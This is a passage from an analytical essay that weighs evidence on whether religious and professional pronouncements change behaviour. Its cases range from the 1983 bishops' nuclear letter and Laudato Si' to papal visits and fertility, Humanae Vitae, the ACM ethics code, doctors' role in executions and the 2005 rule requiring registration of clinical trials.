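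A change in the survey makes the size of the jump harder to judge. In 1984 the center split its sample and asked a third of people the old question, a third about "national defense" and a third about "strengthening national defense". Smith (1984), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Methodological Experiments on the 1984 GSS*, found no significant difference between the three versions among adults as a whole. Wald, who thought the third version did produce different answers, left it out and combined the other two. Greeley had used only responses to the original question. Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found that Catholics and Protestants differed significantly only on the original wording, and concluded that religion made little difference to views on defense. Wald replied that the original question was better because it was more precise.

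Both sides relied on small samples. Each version of the question went to between 350 and 450 people, perhaps a hundred of them Catholic, and chance alone can move a percentage in a group that size by ten points in either direction. The question also asked about military spending in general, whereas the letter was mainly about nuclear weapons. Catholics probably did react to the bishops in 1984, but nobody can say confidently whether their opinion shifted by 20 points or 10.

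In U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988), Jim Castelli, a journalist who wrote a book about the letter, credited it with the gap between two measures of Catholic support for a nuclear freeze. Gallup's polls between 1982 and 1984 found 70 to 84 per cent support, while a 1983 University of Notre Dame study found 92 per cent. But the Notre Dame researchers surveyed parishioners, who are more active than the average Catholic, so the two results describe different groups. Castelli also remarked that the letter reflected what most American Catholics already thought, which, if true, left it less room to change their views.

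### How many people heard it

Most Catholics did not learn of the letter in church. In a survey of the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 per cent of parishioners said they had heard about it from the pulpit. The bishops' conference sent out information but gave parishes no programme for discussing it. By 1987 fewer than a third of Catholics said they were familiar with the letter. Wald compares this with a poll in which six times as many Americans could name the judge on a television courtroom show as could name the chief justice.

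In a 1989 survey, 28 per cent of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, nearly the same as the figure for Protestants, while more than 70 per cent had heard guidance from the clergy on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. The bishops had spent two and a half years on their text but left its delivery to priests, who mostly preached about other subjects.

The effect of a pronouncement on opinion is roughly the share of people who hear it multiplied by the share of those who accept it. The lasting effect is that result multiplied by the share who keep the new view. The table below applies this to 1,000 Catholics. The figures for reach are close to the survey results above, but the other two are invented for illustration: one listener in five changes their mind, and one in four of those still holds the new view four years later.

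| Reach | Hear the message | Change their minds | Still hold the new view after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as from the pulpit in Richmond | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 30%, near the share who knew of the letter in 1987 | 300 | 60 | 15 |
| 70%, as for preaching on abortion | 700 | 140 | 35 |

Even in the bottom row, the lasting change is only 3.5 points, which a national poll that includes 400 Catholics could not reliably detect. So a poll that finds no change after four years can't rule out a small lasting effect.

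The same multiplication makes a 20-point jump look too big for the letter to have caused. If only 30 per cent of Catholics ever heard of it, two-thirds of them would have had to change their minds, and few political messages are that persuasive. More people may have heard of the letter in 1983, when it was in the news, than could remember it in 1987. Wald also suggests that some Catholics absorbed the bishops' arguments without knowing where they came from. He cites research in which people who knew that the bishops were behind the message were neither more nor less likely to accept it, which is evidence against the idea that a bishop's authority is what persuades.

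### *Laudato Si'* and the climate

In *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis wrote that there was a solid scientific consensus that the climate was warming and that protecting the environment was a religious duty. Campaigners hoped he could reach American conservatives, especially conservative Catholics. In a Pew survey taken before the encyclical, 62 per cent of Catholic Democrats and 24 per cent of Catholic Republicans believed that human activity was changing the climate, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*.

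Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*, compared 1,381 telephone interviews from the week before the encyclical with 1,374 from about two weeks after it. They found no general rise in concern about the climate. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more worried than liberals who hadn't, but conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics resolved the conflict between their pope and their political allies by rating the pope as less credible on the subject.

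Li concluded that the message "backfired" with conservatives, but this study design cannot establish that, because people were not randomly assigned to hear of the encyclical. Conservatives who follow politics closely were more likely to hear of it, and also more likely to have heard years of argument against climate policy. They may have been just as sceptical in May, before it was released.

A panel survey partly solves this problem because it records what the same people thought beforehand. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017) describes a study in which Landrum and colleagues interviewed 602 people before and after the encyclical. Awareness of the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, or on whether they thought it would hurt the poor most. It did make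 them rate Francis as more credible on the climate, and those who found him credible were more worried. But the gain in credibility was largest among liberals, most of whom were already worried.

These two papers are closer to one piece of evidence than two, because the 602 people came from the same 1,381 first interviews that Li and colleagues used. Fewer than half of that group completed a second interview.

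### Churchgoers, and facts against duties

A separate panel study found that Francis had more influence. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, used a national survey that questioned the same people in March and October 2015. They expected the encyclical to matter most to Catholics who went to church at least once a week, since they were the most likely to hear about it and take it seriously. They measured support for action by averaging four answers, each on a scale from 1 to 5, about whether Congress, President Obama, companies and citizens should do more about global warming.

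Weekly Catholic churchgoers moved towards wanting more action by an estimated 0.09 points more than people who were neither Catholic nor weekly churchgoers, and by about 0.2 points more than less observant Catholics. Their shift was 0.27 points larger than their religion and their churchgoing would separately predict, but the separate estimates for being Catholic and for attending weekly were both slightly negative, which makes the net differences smaller. Both differences are small, and the statistical model did little to predict who changed.

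The results on belief are weaker. Weekly Catholic churchgoers became more likely to call global warming a religious issue, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. Among Catholics as a whole, the encyclical had no clear effect on certainty that the planet was warming. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also looked at the 181 people in the panel who had doubted global warming in March, and found that the weekly Catholic churchgoers among them became more certain that it was real (p = .079, or about one time in thirteen). There were probably no more than about twenty of these churchgoers.

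They found that people who became more certain that the planet was warming also came to want more action, whereas people who newly saw it as a religious issue moved much less. This suggests that popes persuade people about policy by convincing them of the facts, and that the moral appeal adds little. That would be surprising for a moral authority, since scientists would seem better placed to supply the facts.

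There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the two beliefs and the policy view all changed between the same two interviews, so we can't tell from the survey which changed first. Someone who had warmed to climate policy for other reasons might then have felt surer of the science. Second, people could express their certainty at nine levels but had only three for whether global warming was a religious issue, and a cruder scale tends to make a relationship look weaker. Someone who already saw the climate as a major religious duty in March couldn't report a stronger conviction in October.

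Schonfeld and Winter-Levy point out that people in the comparison group could also hear about the encyclical, so the true effect may have been larger than their estimate. The comparison group did become more concerned over the same months. Francis's visit to the United States that September may explain some of the change in both that group and the churchgoers.

They also used a European survey that happened to be under way when the encyclical came out, comparing interviews from the 15 days before and after it. In Hungary, Israel, Lithuania, Poland and Portugal, Catholics came to identify more with somebody who cares for nature, relative to other people, by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. The sample was 815 people, and the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

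### What the experiments add

*The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*, by Jacobs, describes an online experiment that Schuldt and colleagues ran in May 2016, eleven months after the encyclical. They showed half of 1,212 American adults a photograph of Francis and asked them how familiar they were with his views on the climate. Then they asked everyone whether climate change was a moral issue. Of those who saw the photograph, 51 per cent said it was, against 46 per cent of the others. The gap was wider among Republicans, at 39 per cent against 30.

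With about 600 people in each group, chance could commonly produce a gap of up to about five points, and the Republican figures come from far fewer people. Republicans also felt no more personal responsibility for climate change after seeing the pope, with 36 per cent in both groups. Among Democrats, the figure was 64 per cent for those who saw the pope and 56 per cent for those who didn't. Many people in both groups had already heard about Francis and the climate, and none had to read any of the encyclical, so Schuldt and colleagues measured the effect of a reminder.

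*Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division* (Buckley 2020) reports a survey experiment on a national sample of Catholic voters in late 2015, which compared a message from Francis with a similar one from unnamed environmental leaders. This is a better test of papal authority because it separates the argument from the person making it. Conservative and very religious Catholics responded to Francis, but no more than other Catholics did. Responses differed most between people who already approved of his leadership and people who did not.

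These studies disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions. Answers about how serious climate change is barely changed, while answers about whether it is a moral or religious matter changed a little in both Schuldt's experiment and the churchgoers' panel. A conservative can accept that the climate raises moral questions and still think the danger is exaggerated. Timing mattered too, since Annenberg's researchers began calling people back within weeks, whereas the October panel interviewed people after months of sermons and news.

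A national poll will also show almost no change if liberals become more concerned and conservatives less. A net change is easier to find among weekly churchgoers, because more of them hear the message and more trust the speaker, though any sample includes fewer of them. A review co-written by Landrum (2022) concludes that the country as a whole showed small and possibly temporary rises in concern and in the belief that climate change is a moral issue, with conservatives less responsive. That seems about right, and it resembles the reaction to the bishops in 1983, when the Catholics closest to the church changed their views most and the effect faded.

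### How deep does the nuclear taboo run?

People can hold a principle firmly until they have to give something up for it. In 1988, U.S. Catholic reported a survey of its readers in which 82 per cent did not think it morally permissible to launch nuclear weapons, and 75 per cent thought no war involving such weapons could be just. Readers of a Catholic magazine are hardly typical, and the questions did not include any sacrifice that refusing would require.

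In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building nuclear weapons at a laboratory in Syria and that the United States could bomb it with either conventional or nuclear weapons. When both were equally likely to work, only about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. If Americans had considered using nuclear weapons unthinkable, as a real taboo requires, the odds of success should have made little difference.

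Sagan and Valentino's next experiment, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), described a war in which the United States could either invade Iran, at a cost of 20,000 American soldiers' lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to force a surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 per cent preferred it when it would kill two million. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the attack. The attack would break both limits that the American bishops had set out in 1983, because the United States would be using nuclear weapons first and against a city.

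About two-thirds of respondents chose a conventional air raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians over the invasion, some eleven points more than chose the nuclear bomb. So some people did object to nuclear weapons as such, though not a majority. The larger surprise was how many respondents would accept the deaths of foreign civilians, whichever weapon was used.

Later researchers have varied the wording to see how fixed these attitudes are. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, reran the conventional version and found that support fell when they prompted people to think about the law and ethics of killing civilians. Koch and Wells (2021), in *Still Taboo?*, found that support for nuclear use dropped when respondents read a vivid account of what the weapons do to people. Both results suggest that many people hold the norm but apply it only when something reminds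 them of it. Churches and physicians can remind them, if they reach people at the right moment.

In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel similar questions and found substantial support for nuclear strikes in all four countries, with the most in Israel.

Opinion has still shifted over the long run. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans told Gallup they approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, and by 2015 a Pew survey put approval at 56 per cent. But protest movements, schools, novels and the Cold War itself all contributed to the change, and we can't tell from the polls how much of it came from churches or scientists.

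How much the surveys weaken Tannenwald's argument depends on whether the norm has to restrain the public or leaders. A respondent who approves of bombing Mashhad has spent a few minutes on an invented story and has no responsibility for the result, while a president has to think about advisers, allies and a place in history. Tannenwald's evidence came mostly from leaders and their officials, and the surveys don't refute it. They do weaken the part of her account in which leaders held back for fear of public anger. If most voters would approve of a nuclear strike that saved American soldiers, a president who expected them to punish it would be misjudging them. Restraint would then depend on that mistake or on what the president and a few officials believe themselves.

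## Natural experiments: do pronouncements change conduct?

After a bishop speaks, people can change what they tell pollsters without changing what they do. To detect a change in conduct, researchers need records of it, and reproduction is the best-measured example. Governments record births, marriages and legal abortions by date, and household surveys collect the birth dates of women's children. Because conception occurs about nine months before birth, researchers also know when an effect should appear in the figures. Papal visits suit this kind of study because their dates are published and the popes' views on reproduction are well known.

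These studies can show whether a moral authority's words change what private people do, and for how long, but not how a board of directors would respond when deciding whether to sell a product, or a laboratory when deciding whether to run an experiment. A couple decides in private whether to have a child. Nobody can sack them for it, and no competitor gains if they do as the pope asks. An engineer who agrees with a sermon may have no power to act on it at work. Laboratories' conduct is also harder to study, because no registry records what they do each month.

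### Brazil in 1991

John Paul II spent ten days in Brazil in October 1991. By chance, interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys, an American-funded programme, were questioning women there from September to December. Bassi and Rasul (2017), in *Persuasion*, compared the women who answered before the visit with those who answered during and after it. Intentions to use contraception fell by more than 40 per cent, and the frequency of unprotected sex rose by 30 per cent. Using later surveys, they also found that births rose by 1.6 per cent nine months after the visit.

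The pope changed his emphasis but gave Brazilians no new information about Catholic doctrine. *The power of Papal persuasion* (2017), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that he used the words "marriage" and "children" more than twice as often as on his 1980 visit. He also spoke about abortion, contraceptives and sterilisation, which he had not mentioned in 1980.

The before-and-after comparison has two weaknesses. Survey teams usually work through a country area by area, so the women interviewed in November may have differed from those interviewed in September. Some women may also have said what they thought the pope would want to hear. The extra births at least partly resolve the second problem. But births rose by only 1.6 per cent while intentions fell by 40 per cent, so most of the change in stated intentions probably never led to a change in conduct, or did so for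 only a few weeks.

Surveys in 1996 and 2006 showed no change in the total number of children women had. Some couples had simply had a baby sooner.

### Sixteen visits to Latin America

Iyer, Lopez de Mesa Moyano and Moorthy (2024), in *Religion and Demography*, studied 16 of John Paul II's visits to 13 Latin American countries between 1979 and 1996. They counted back nine months from the birth dates of each woman's children, taken from the same survey programme, to work out whether she had conceived in each month before and after the visit. They then compared each woman with herself, allowing for her age, the children she already had, the season and a steady trend over time.

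Conceptions did not rise in the month of a papal visit, but they rose in the years after 15 of the 16 visits. The monthly chance of conceiving, usually about 1.5 per cent, rose by an average of 0.43 percentage points. The increases ranged from 10 per cent in Nicaragua to 40 per cent in Colombia and Paraguay. Conceptions rose more when the pope spoke about marriage, abortion or contraception. When he condemned sex before marriage, more people married but fewer women conceived.

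The 0.43 figure is hard to believe. It includes any departure from a straight-line trend in the years after the pope's visit, whatever the cause, and Latin American fertility was falling fast and unevenly at the time. When Iyer and colleagues pooled the countries and allowed for each calendar year separately, the lasting rise was only 0.06 points among women in the regions he visited, or about 4 per cent. The Kellogg Institute at Notre Dame, Iyer's university, estimates 220,000 to 251,000 additional births in total. That is less than 3 per cent of one year's births in the 13 countries, which had roughly nine million a year, and doesn't fit with rises of 10 to 40 per cent that lasted for years.

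The finding about the speeches is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on only 16 visits, however many women are in the sample. The pope explicitly mentioned abortion, contraception or sterilisation during six of those visits, and any other difference between those six countries and the rest could produce the same pattern.

The effect was larger among women who did not call themselves Catholic, and among educated women and households with a car. Crux's *New research finds John Paul II effect on boosting fertility* (2025) takes this to mean that the pope influenced more than just committed Catholics. Iyer and colleagues suggest that committed Catholics already followed the teaching and had less to change. That is possible, but a stronger effect outside the pope's church could also mean that something else was raising births. Only seven of the 16 surveys asked about religion.

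### Abortions in Italy

Farina and Pathania (2019) had better records for *Papal visits and abortions*, because Italy has counted legal abortions by province and month since 1979. They examined 129 papal visits to Italian provinces up to 2012, 100 by John Paul II and 29 by Benedict XVI. They compared each province with its own trend and with trends elsewhere in Italy over the same period.

Abortions hardly changed for two months after the visit, ran 10 to 20 per cent below the expected level from the third month to about the fourteenth, and then returned to normal. Women usually discover a pregnancy six to eight weeks after conception and need a few more weeks to arrange an abortion, so a fall that begins in the third month suggests that unintended pregnancies became rarer from about the time of the visit.

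The birth figures support this. Italian women aborted about one pregnancy in five, so births would have risen by about 3.7 per cent if 15 per cent of those abortions had become births. Farina and Pathania can rule out a rise of much more than 1.2 per cent. Couples must have abstained more or used more contraception. If they used contraception, the pope's visit led some of them to break the Church's rule against it to avoid an abortion, which the Church considers a graver wrong.

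Popes do not choose provinces at random, and a visit might coincide with a local church campaign. But abortions were not already falling in the months before visits, which makes that explanation less likely. Some women may have turned to illegal providers, who accounted for about 30 per cent of Italian abortions in 1983 by one estimate. Farina and Pathania argue that such a switch would have shown up at once. Weekly church attendance among women rose by about one percentage point after a visit, from a base of 42 per cent. The rise disappeared after three months, while abortions stayed low for most of another year, and Farina and Pathania admit that they can't fully explain the mismatch. The fall in abortions was more than twice as large when the pope mentioned abortion, but the margins of error are so wide that the difference could be due to chance.

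### Why the studies disagree about duration

Births rise nine months later in Brazil, and the effect lasts about a year in Italy and two to five years in the study of 13 countries. These results differ partly because the studies tracked births for different lengths of time. Iyer and colleagues used surveys taken a few years after each visit, when many of the women were still having children. Most of the rise was in first births, and in such a survey a woman who has her first baby at 21 instead of 24 is indistinguishable from one who will end up with an extra child. Bassi and Rasul followed Brazilian births for 15 years and found that only the timing had changed, so the longer effect elsewhere in Latin America may also be a shift in timing.

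Farina and Pathania point out that papal visits to Brazil are rare, whereas popes visited about five Italian provinces a year, so Brazilians may have reacted more strongly. The studies of Brazil and Italy also test for a sharp change just after a known date, which a slow social trend can't easily produce. That makes them more believable than the other studies, and the effects they found were shorter-lived.

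A ten-day visit is also brief compared with years of television. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied Brazil from 1970 to 1991, as the Globo network's signal spread to new areas. Its serials showed families much smaller than real ones, and women in areas that received the signal had significantly fewer children.

### *Humanae Vitae*

In July 1968 Pope Paul VI issued *Humanae Vitae*, an encyclical to the whole Catholic world that upheld the ban on artificial contraception, including the pill, which had been on sale in the United States since 1960. *The Billings Ovulation Method and Catholic Women's Health Activism*, a history of natural family planning in Ireland, describes how many Catholics had expected him to relax the rule.

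American Catholics were already turning to contraception before the encyclical. EWTN's *Consequences of the Contraceptive Mentality*, from a Catholic broadcaster that supports the ban, quotes survey figures for Catholic women who used a method other than rhythm, the timing of sex to avoid fertile days. The share rose from 30 per cent in 1955 to 51 per cent in 1965 and 68 per cent in 1970. The rise sped up from about two points a year before 1965 to more than three a year between 1965 and 1970, the period in which the encyclical appeared. The demographers Westoff and Bumpass (1973) titled their paper *The revolution in birth control practices of U.S. Roman Catholics*, and the word "revolution" seems justified.

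The encyclical reached all Catholics at the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with. Use of the pill might have risen even faster without the encyclical, but it still rose, and young Catholics were the least likely to comply. By 1970, according to the Catholic magazine Commonweal, 78 per cent of Catholic wives aged 20 to 24 were limiting their families by methods the Church forbade.

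American Catholics had much larger families than other Americans during the baby boom, but Westoff and Jones (1979), in *The end of "Catholic" fertility*, used five national surveys to show that the two groups had nearly the same fertility by the mid-1970s. Mosher and Hendershot repeated the analysis in 1984 and found a larger gap. They also found that Catholic wives who often took communion still had more children than those who took it less often, and that this difference was not shrinking. The most devout may have continued to follow the teaching, or couples who wanted large families may have been more likely to stay devout.

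Many of the clergy would not enforce the ban. Later in 1968 *Time* reported that the bishops of Austria, Britain and Canada had joined those taking a softer line. The Austrian bishops recommended rhythm or abstinence but reassured Catholics who rejected the ruling "for ethical reasons". *The Contraceptive Pill in Ireland c.1964–79* mentions a priest in Cork who would absolve women on the pill, and quotes a campaigner who said in 1979 that many women had stopped telling their priests about it. The campaigner estimated that 70,000 Irish women were taking the pill and suggested that not all of them were using it only to regulate their cycles.

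The encyclical may also have weakened the Church's authority. According to Commonweal, few people left because of it, but many withdrew emotionally and went to Mass less often. In recent American survey data reported in National Catholic Reporter's *Is Catholic teaching on birth control driving people from the pews?*, 68 per cent of Catholics said they had used the pill, compared with 74 per cent of evangelicals and 81 per cent of mainline Protestants.

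### The nuns

Within a generation, fertility in Catholic Europe fell from the highest in western Europe to the lowest. In *From Empty Pews to Empty Cradles*, Berman, Iannaccone and Ragusa (2012) attribute part of the fall to a decline in the number of nuns, who had made large families cheaper by running schools, hospitals and nurseries. Until 1966, nuns looked after about 70 per cent of the children in Italy's nursery schools and kindergartens.

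The natural experiment is the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, at which the world's bishops changed much of Catholic practice. In several countries the number of nuns had been growing until the Council and began to fall soon after. Liberal Catholics say that nuns left because the Council raised hopes of reform and then disappointed them. Conservatives say that it lowered the special standing of religious life. Neither explanation involves birth rates. The loss varied widely by country. Between 1960 and 2000 Ireland went from 60 nuns per 10,000 Catholics to 32, while Portugal had seven at both dates.

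Berman and colleagues compared changes in fertility over five-year periods in 13 European countries. Fertility fell further where the number of nuns fell further, by an amount they describe as 300 to 400 children per nun. That phrase is misleading because they measured fertility as children per woman over a lifetime, but nuns per head of the whole population. Only about a quarter of the population are women of childbearing age, so one nun fewer goes with two or three fewer births a year. For Ireland, their estimate implies a loss of about one child per woman, roughly half of the actual fall. Across all the countries, the loss of nuns accounts for about 30 per cent of the decline that women's employment does not explain.

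The estimate is reliable only if nothing else drove both changes. By 1970 a young woman who might once have entered a convent had other prospects, and the same prospects could have led her sister to have fewer children. Berman and colleagues answer that the number of nuns began to fall too suddenly to reflect a gradual change in attitudes. That is a fair point, though much else also changed suddenly in the late 1960s. The result holds without Ireland, which lost the most nuns. When they limited the data to 1960–75, the years closest to the Council, the estimate was about the same size but too uncertain to rely on.

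They also tested whether the number of nuns or the number of priests better predicted fertility. If preaching drove fertility, the number of priests should be the better predictor, since priests deliver most of the doctrine, but only the number of nuns predicted it. The test is weak because the two numbers declined together so closely, but its result agrees with the rest of the evidence.

### Pronouncement with and without organisation

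The Catholic rule on contraception was the same in Dublin and Lisbon, and in 1960 and 1975, so it can't alone explain why fertility fell at different times and speeds. Differences in the number of nuns explain some of the variation. A ban on the pill leaves couples to bear the cost of another child, but a convent that runs a free or cheap nursery takes on part of that cost, whether or not the couple agree with the pope. Catholic hospitals also affect people regardless of their beliefs, since they refuse sterilisation even to patients who don't know the Church's teaching.

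However, nuns did not open nurseries to raise the birth rate, so the larger families were mostly a side effect. The study shows that an organisation can change what people do, but not that people had accepted the Church's teaching. The effect also shrank when the staff left.

Some pronouncements are backed by an incentive instead of an organisation. In 2008 Patriarch Ilia II, the head of the Georgian Orthodox Church, offered to baptise couples' third and later children himself, according to Crux. *Pacem in Terris* (Endrich and Gutmann, 2025) finds that governments improved their human rights record in anticipation of a papal visit, and attributes this to the pope's ability to give or withhold approval. Before John Paul II visited Cuba in 1998, the Church drew up a list of political prisoners it wanted freed, and the government released about half of them during or soon after the visit, according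 to Universität Hamburg's *Pope's Visit Improves Human Rights in Host Country*.

This case is closer to a company's situation than a couple's private decisions are, because a government is an organisation with a reputation to protect. But the Church was bargaining over a list of names with a government that wanted a successful visit, and the Church had much less to bargain with once the pope had gone home.

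## Compliance studies: who obeys professional codes, and why

Unlike a couple who ignore a pope's views on contraception, a doctor or programmer who ignores a professional code has to answer to colleagues, an employer and sometimes a licensing board. A code therefore ought to have a better chance of changing conduct than a sermon does.

### How researchers measure obedience

The most direct way to measure compliance is an audit, in which researchers list everyone a rule covers and count how many followed it. Compiling the list is usually the hard part, because people who break a rule rarely volunteer to be on it. A public registry helps because its entries are dated, so outsiders can work out who is late.

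When conduct leaves no public record, researchers ask people what they would do. To study professional codes, they use randomised survey experiments with vignettes, which are short descriptions of a dilemma. This method measures only intentions, which people can state without having to act on them.

The last kind of evidence comes from cases where someone was caught breaking a rule. These cases show who punishes offenders, what the penalties are, and whether anyone repeats the offence. Few such cases exist, and nobody knows how many offenders escape notice.

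### Showing programmers a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 2018. Programmers need no licence, so the ACM's strongest penalty for breaking the code is expulsion. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affected people's decisions.

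The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, with most of the professionals over 40. Each imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company stood for strong ethical standards. The others read that it stood for the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then answered 11 vignettes, in random order, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". The dilemmas came from programmers' questions on an online forum, an earlier study of business students, and two scandals, one of which was Volkswagen's use of software that cut a car's emissions only during inspections.

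The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. McNamara and colleagues also tracked the students' clicks and reading time, and the result did not change when they excluded the two students who had barely looked at the code.

The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. On the vignette about a duty to report a problem, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not see it. Chance could easily produce a 12-point gap between groups of about 50, but a real effect of that size would matter. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, which may have had some of the same effect as the code. Several earlier studies in business found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code, and others found no difference.

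Familiarity with a scandal predicted students' answers better. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write software that evaded a test. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. But students weren't randomly assigned to know about the case, and those who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with.

### Doctors in the execution chamber

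The American Medical Association (AMA) has told doctors since 1980 not to take part in executions. They may certify a death that somebody else has declared, but the AMA bars nearly everything else, including monitoring the prisoner's heartbeat. The ban is clear, and most states that execute people want medical help.

Farber, Davis and colleagues (2000), in *Physicians' attitudes about involvement in lethal injection for capital punishment*, asked doctors about eight actions that the AMA forbids. About half of those who received the questionnaire replied. Of these 482 doctors, 80 per cent found at least one action acceptable and 34 per cent found all eight acceptable. Injecting the drugs was acceptable to the fewest, 43 per cent.

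The following year some of the same researchers asked doctors what they would do themselves. In *Physicians' willingness to participate in the process of lethal injection*, 41 per cent said they would perform at least one forbidden action, and a quarter said they would perform five or more. Discover's *To help or at least to do no harm* reports that only 413 of the 1,000 doctors contacted responded, so those with strong feelings either way may be over-represented.

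Only 3 per cent of those doctors knew of any guidelines on the subject, so the survey is weak evidence of whether doctors would knowingly defy their profession. Doctors who felt a duty to society were more willing to help, as were those who approved of the death penalty.

Anaesthesiologists responded differently when a state actually asked them to help with executions. In June 2006 a federal judge ordered Missouri to have a board-certified anaesthesiologist make sure that prisoners were unconscious. Four days later the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists urged its 40,000 members to "steer clear". The state wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists, and within about three weeks it told the judge that none had accepted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missouri Says It Can't Find Execution Doctor*. If one in a hundred had been willing, the state could have expected about three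 acceptances.

The society could not threaten a penalty, so the anaesthesiologists' refusal looks like obedience to a pronouncement. The president's letter was more likely to influence them than the AMA's code, because it reached the right specialists in the week they had to decide. But they may have refused for their own reasons, such as distaste or fear of publicity. Missouri's lawyers also had little reason to search hard for a willing anaesthesiologist, since they wanted the judge to drop the requirement.

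Doctors who took part in executions had little to fear from their profession. *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (2009), a review of the law in all 50 states, found that no medical board had ever disciplined a doctor for helping with a lethal injection. The AMA can expel members, but expulsion doesn't affect their right to practise, and only about a fifth of American doctors belonged to it. It had expelled one doctor over an execution, according to American Medical News (2010).

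State medical boards control licences, but only seven states with the death penalty had written the AMA's ethics into their own rules. North Carolina's was the one board that tried to act. In 2007 it warned doctors that they might face discipline over executions, and the prison department sued. The state supreme court ruled that the board could not punish a doctor for being at an execution, because the legislature that created the board had also required a doctor to be there.

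The same review expressed doubt that boards should step in even where they could. A skilled doctor can spare a prisoner from being paralysed while still conscious, and some doctors take part in executions for that reason. The AMA replies that a doctor's skills are for healing, whatever the motive.

The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body whose certificate most hospitals require, introduced a stronger penalty. From 15 February 2010, it could revoke the certificate of anyone who took part in a lethal injection. The board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) explains that the board adopted the AMA's rule as a condition of certification. The wording of the rule stayed the same, but breaking it could now end a career in most hospitals, as KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections* noted at the time. One anaesthesiologist told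 the *Washington Post*, "It sure will deter me," a remark Cook repeated on the bioethics site BioEdge.

After a newspaper exposed the surgeon who had helped with more than 50 of Missouri's executions, legislators made the execution team's names secret, let its members sue anyone who identified them, and barred licensing boards from punishing them. By 2014 the team included a board-certified anaesthesiologist known in court papers as "M3". The American Civil Liberties Union complained to the certifying board, which replied that it could not act without a name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors assist in executions despite ethics rules* (2014). The threat of losing certification probably deterred some anaesthesiologists, but a state needs only one who is willing to take part.

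After a botched lethal injection in Tennessee in May 2026, dozens of the state's medical professionals told the governor that they should never help with executions by any method (Sweeney 2026, *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics*). Tennessee is one of the seven states whose medical boards had adopted the AMA's code, but only as far as it does not conflict with state law.

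### The journal editors' deadline

Nearly every clinical researcher wants to publish in medical journals, and in 2005 a group of editors began requiring trials to be publicly registered as a condition of publication. Drug companies had been publishing favourable trials and withholding others. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit that accused it of suppressing evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. If every trial is listed in a public register before it begins, outsiders can at least see which results are missing.

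A 1997 American law required researchers to register trials of drugs for serious conditions, and the government opened the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. Compliance was incomplete (Sim and Detmer 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*). Then the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its member journals would not consider papers on unregistered trials. The rule took effect on 13 September 2005 for trials already under way.

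Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries before and after the 13 September deadline. The total rose by 73 per cent in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714, and most of the increase came in the weeks immediately around the deadline. The table covers trials that tested a treatment and excludes purely observational studies.

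| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

The timing is good evidence that the editors caused the rise, because public anger over hidden results had been building for more than a year and there was no reason for it to peak that week. The kinds of trial registered are further evidence. In May, only 4 per cent of the trials companies had registered fell outside the 1997 law, compared with 45 per cent of those they added over the summer. Many of the new university entries came from outside the United States, where the law did not apply but the journals' rule did.

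Part of the jump was a backlog, since trials already running had to register all at once, but the faster pace continued. The registry gained roughly 50 trials a week from 2000 to May 2005, and *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported more than 200 a week in April 2007. The committee had only 12 member journals, but scores of others copied the rule, which left researchers with fewer places to publish an unregistered trial. The rule is still in force, so it easily passes the ten-year test.

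Researchers did what the editors could check, and often little more. Zarin and colleagues found that companies left the main outcome, the result by which a trial would be judged, blank for 24 per cent of the trials they registered that summer. Novartis filled it in for 8 trials out of 239. A company that doesn't name its main outcome in advance can choose a flattering one later. Other entries improved under scrutiny. In May, 91 per cent of Merck's drug trials used vague labels instead of the drug's name, but by October fewer than 1 per cent did.

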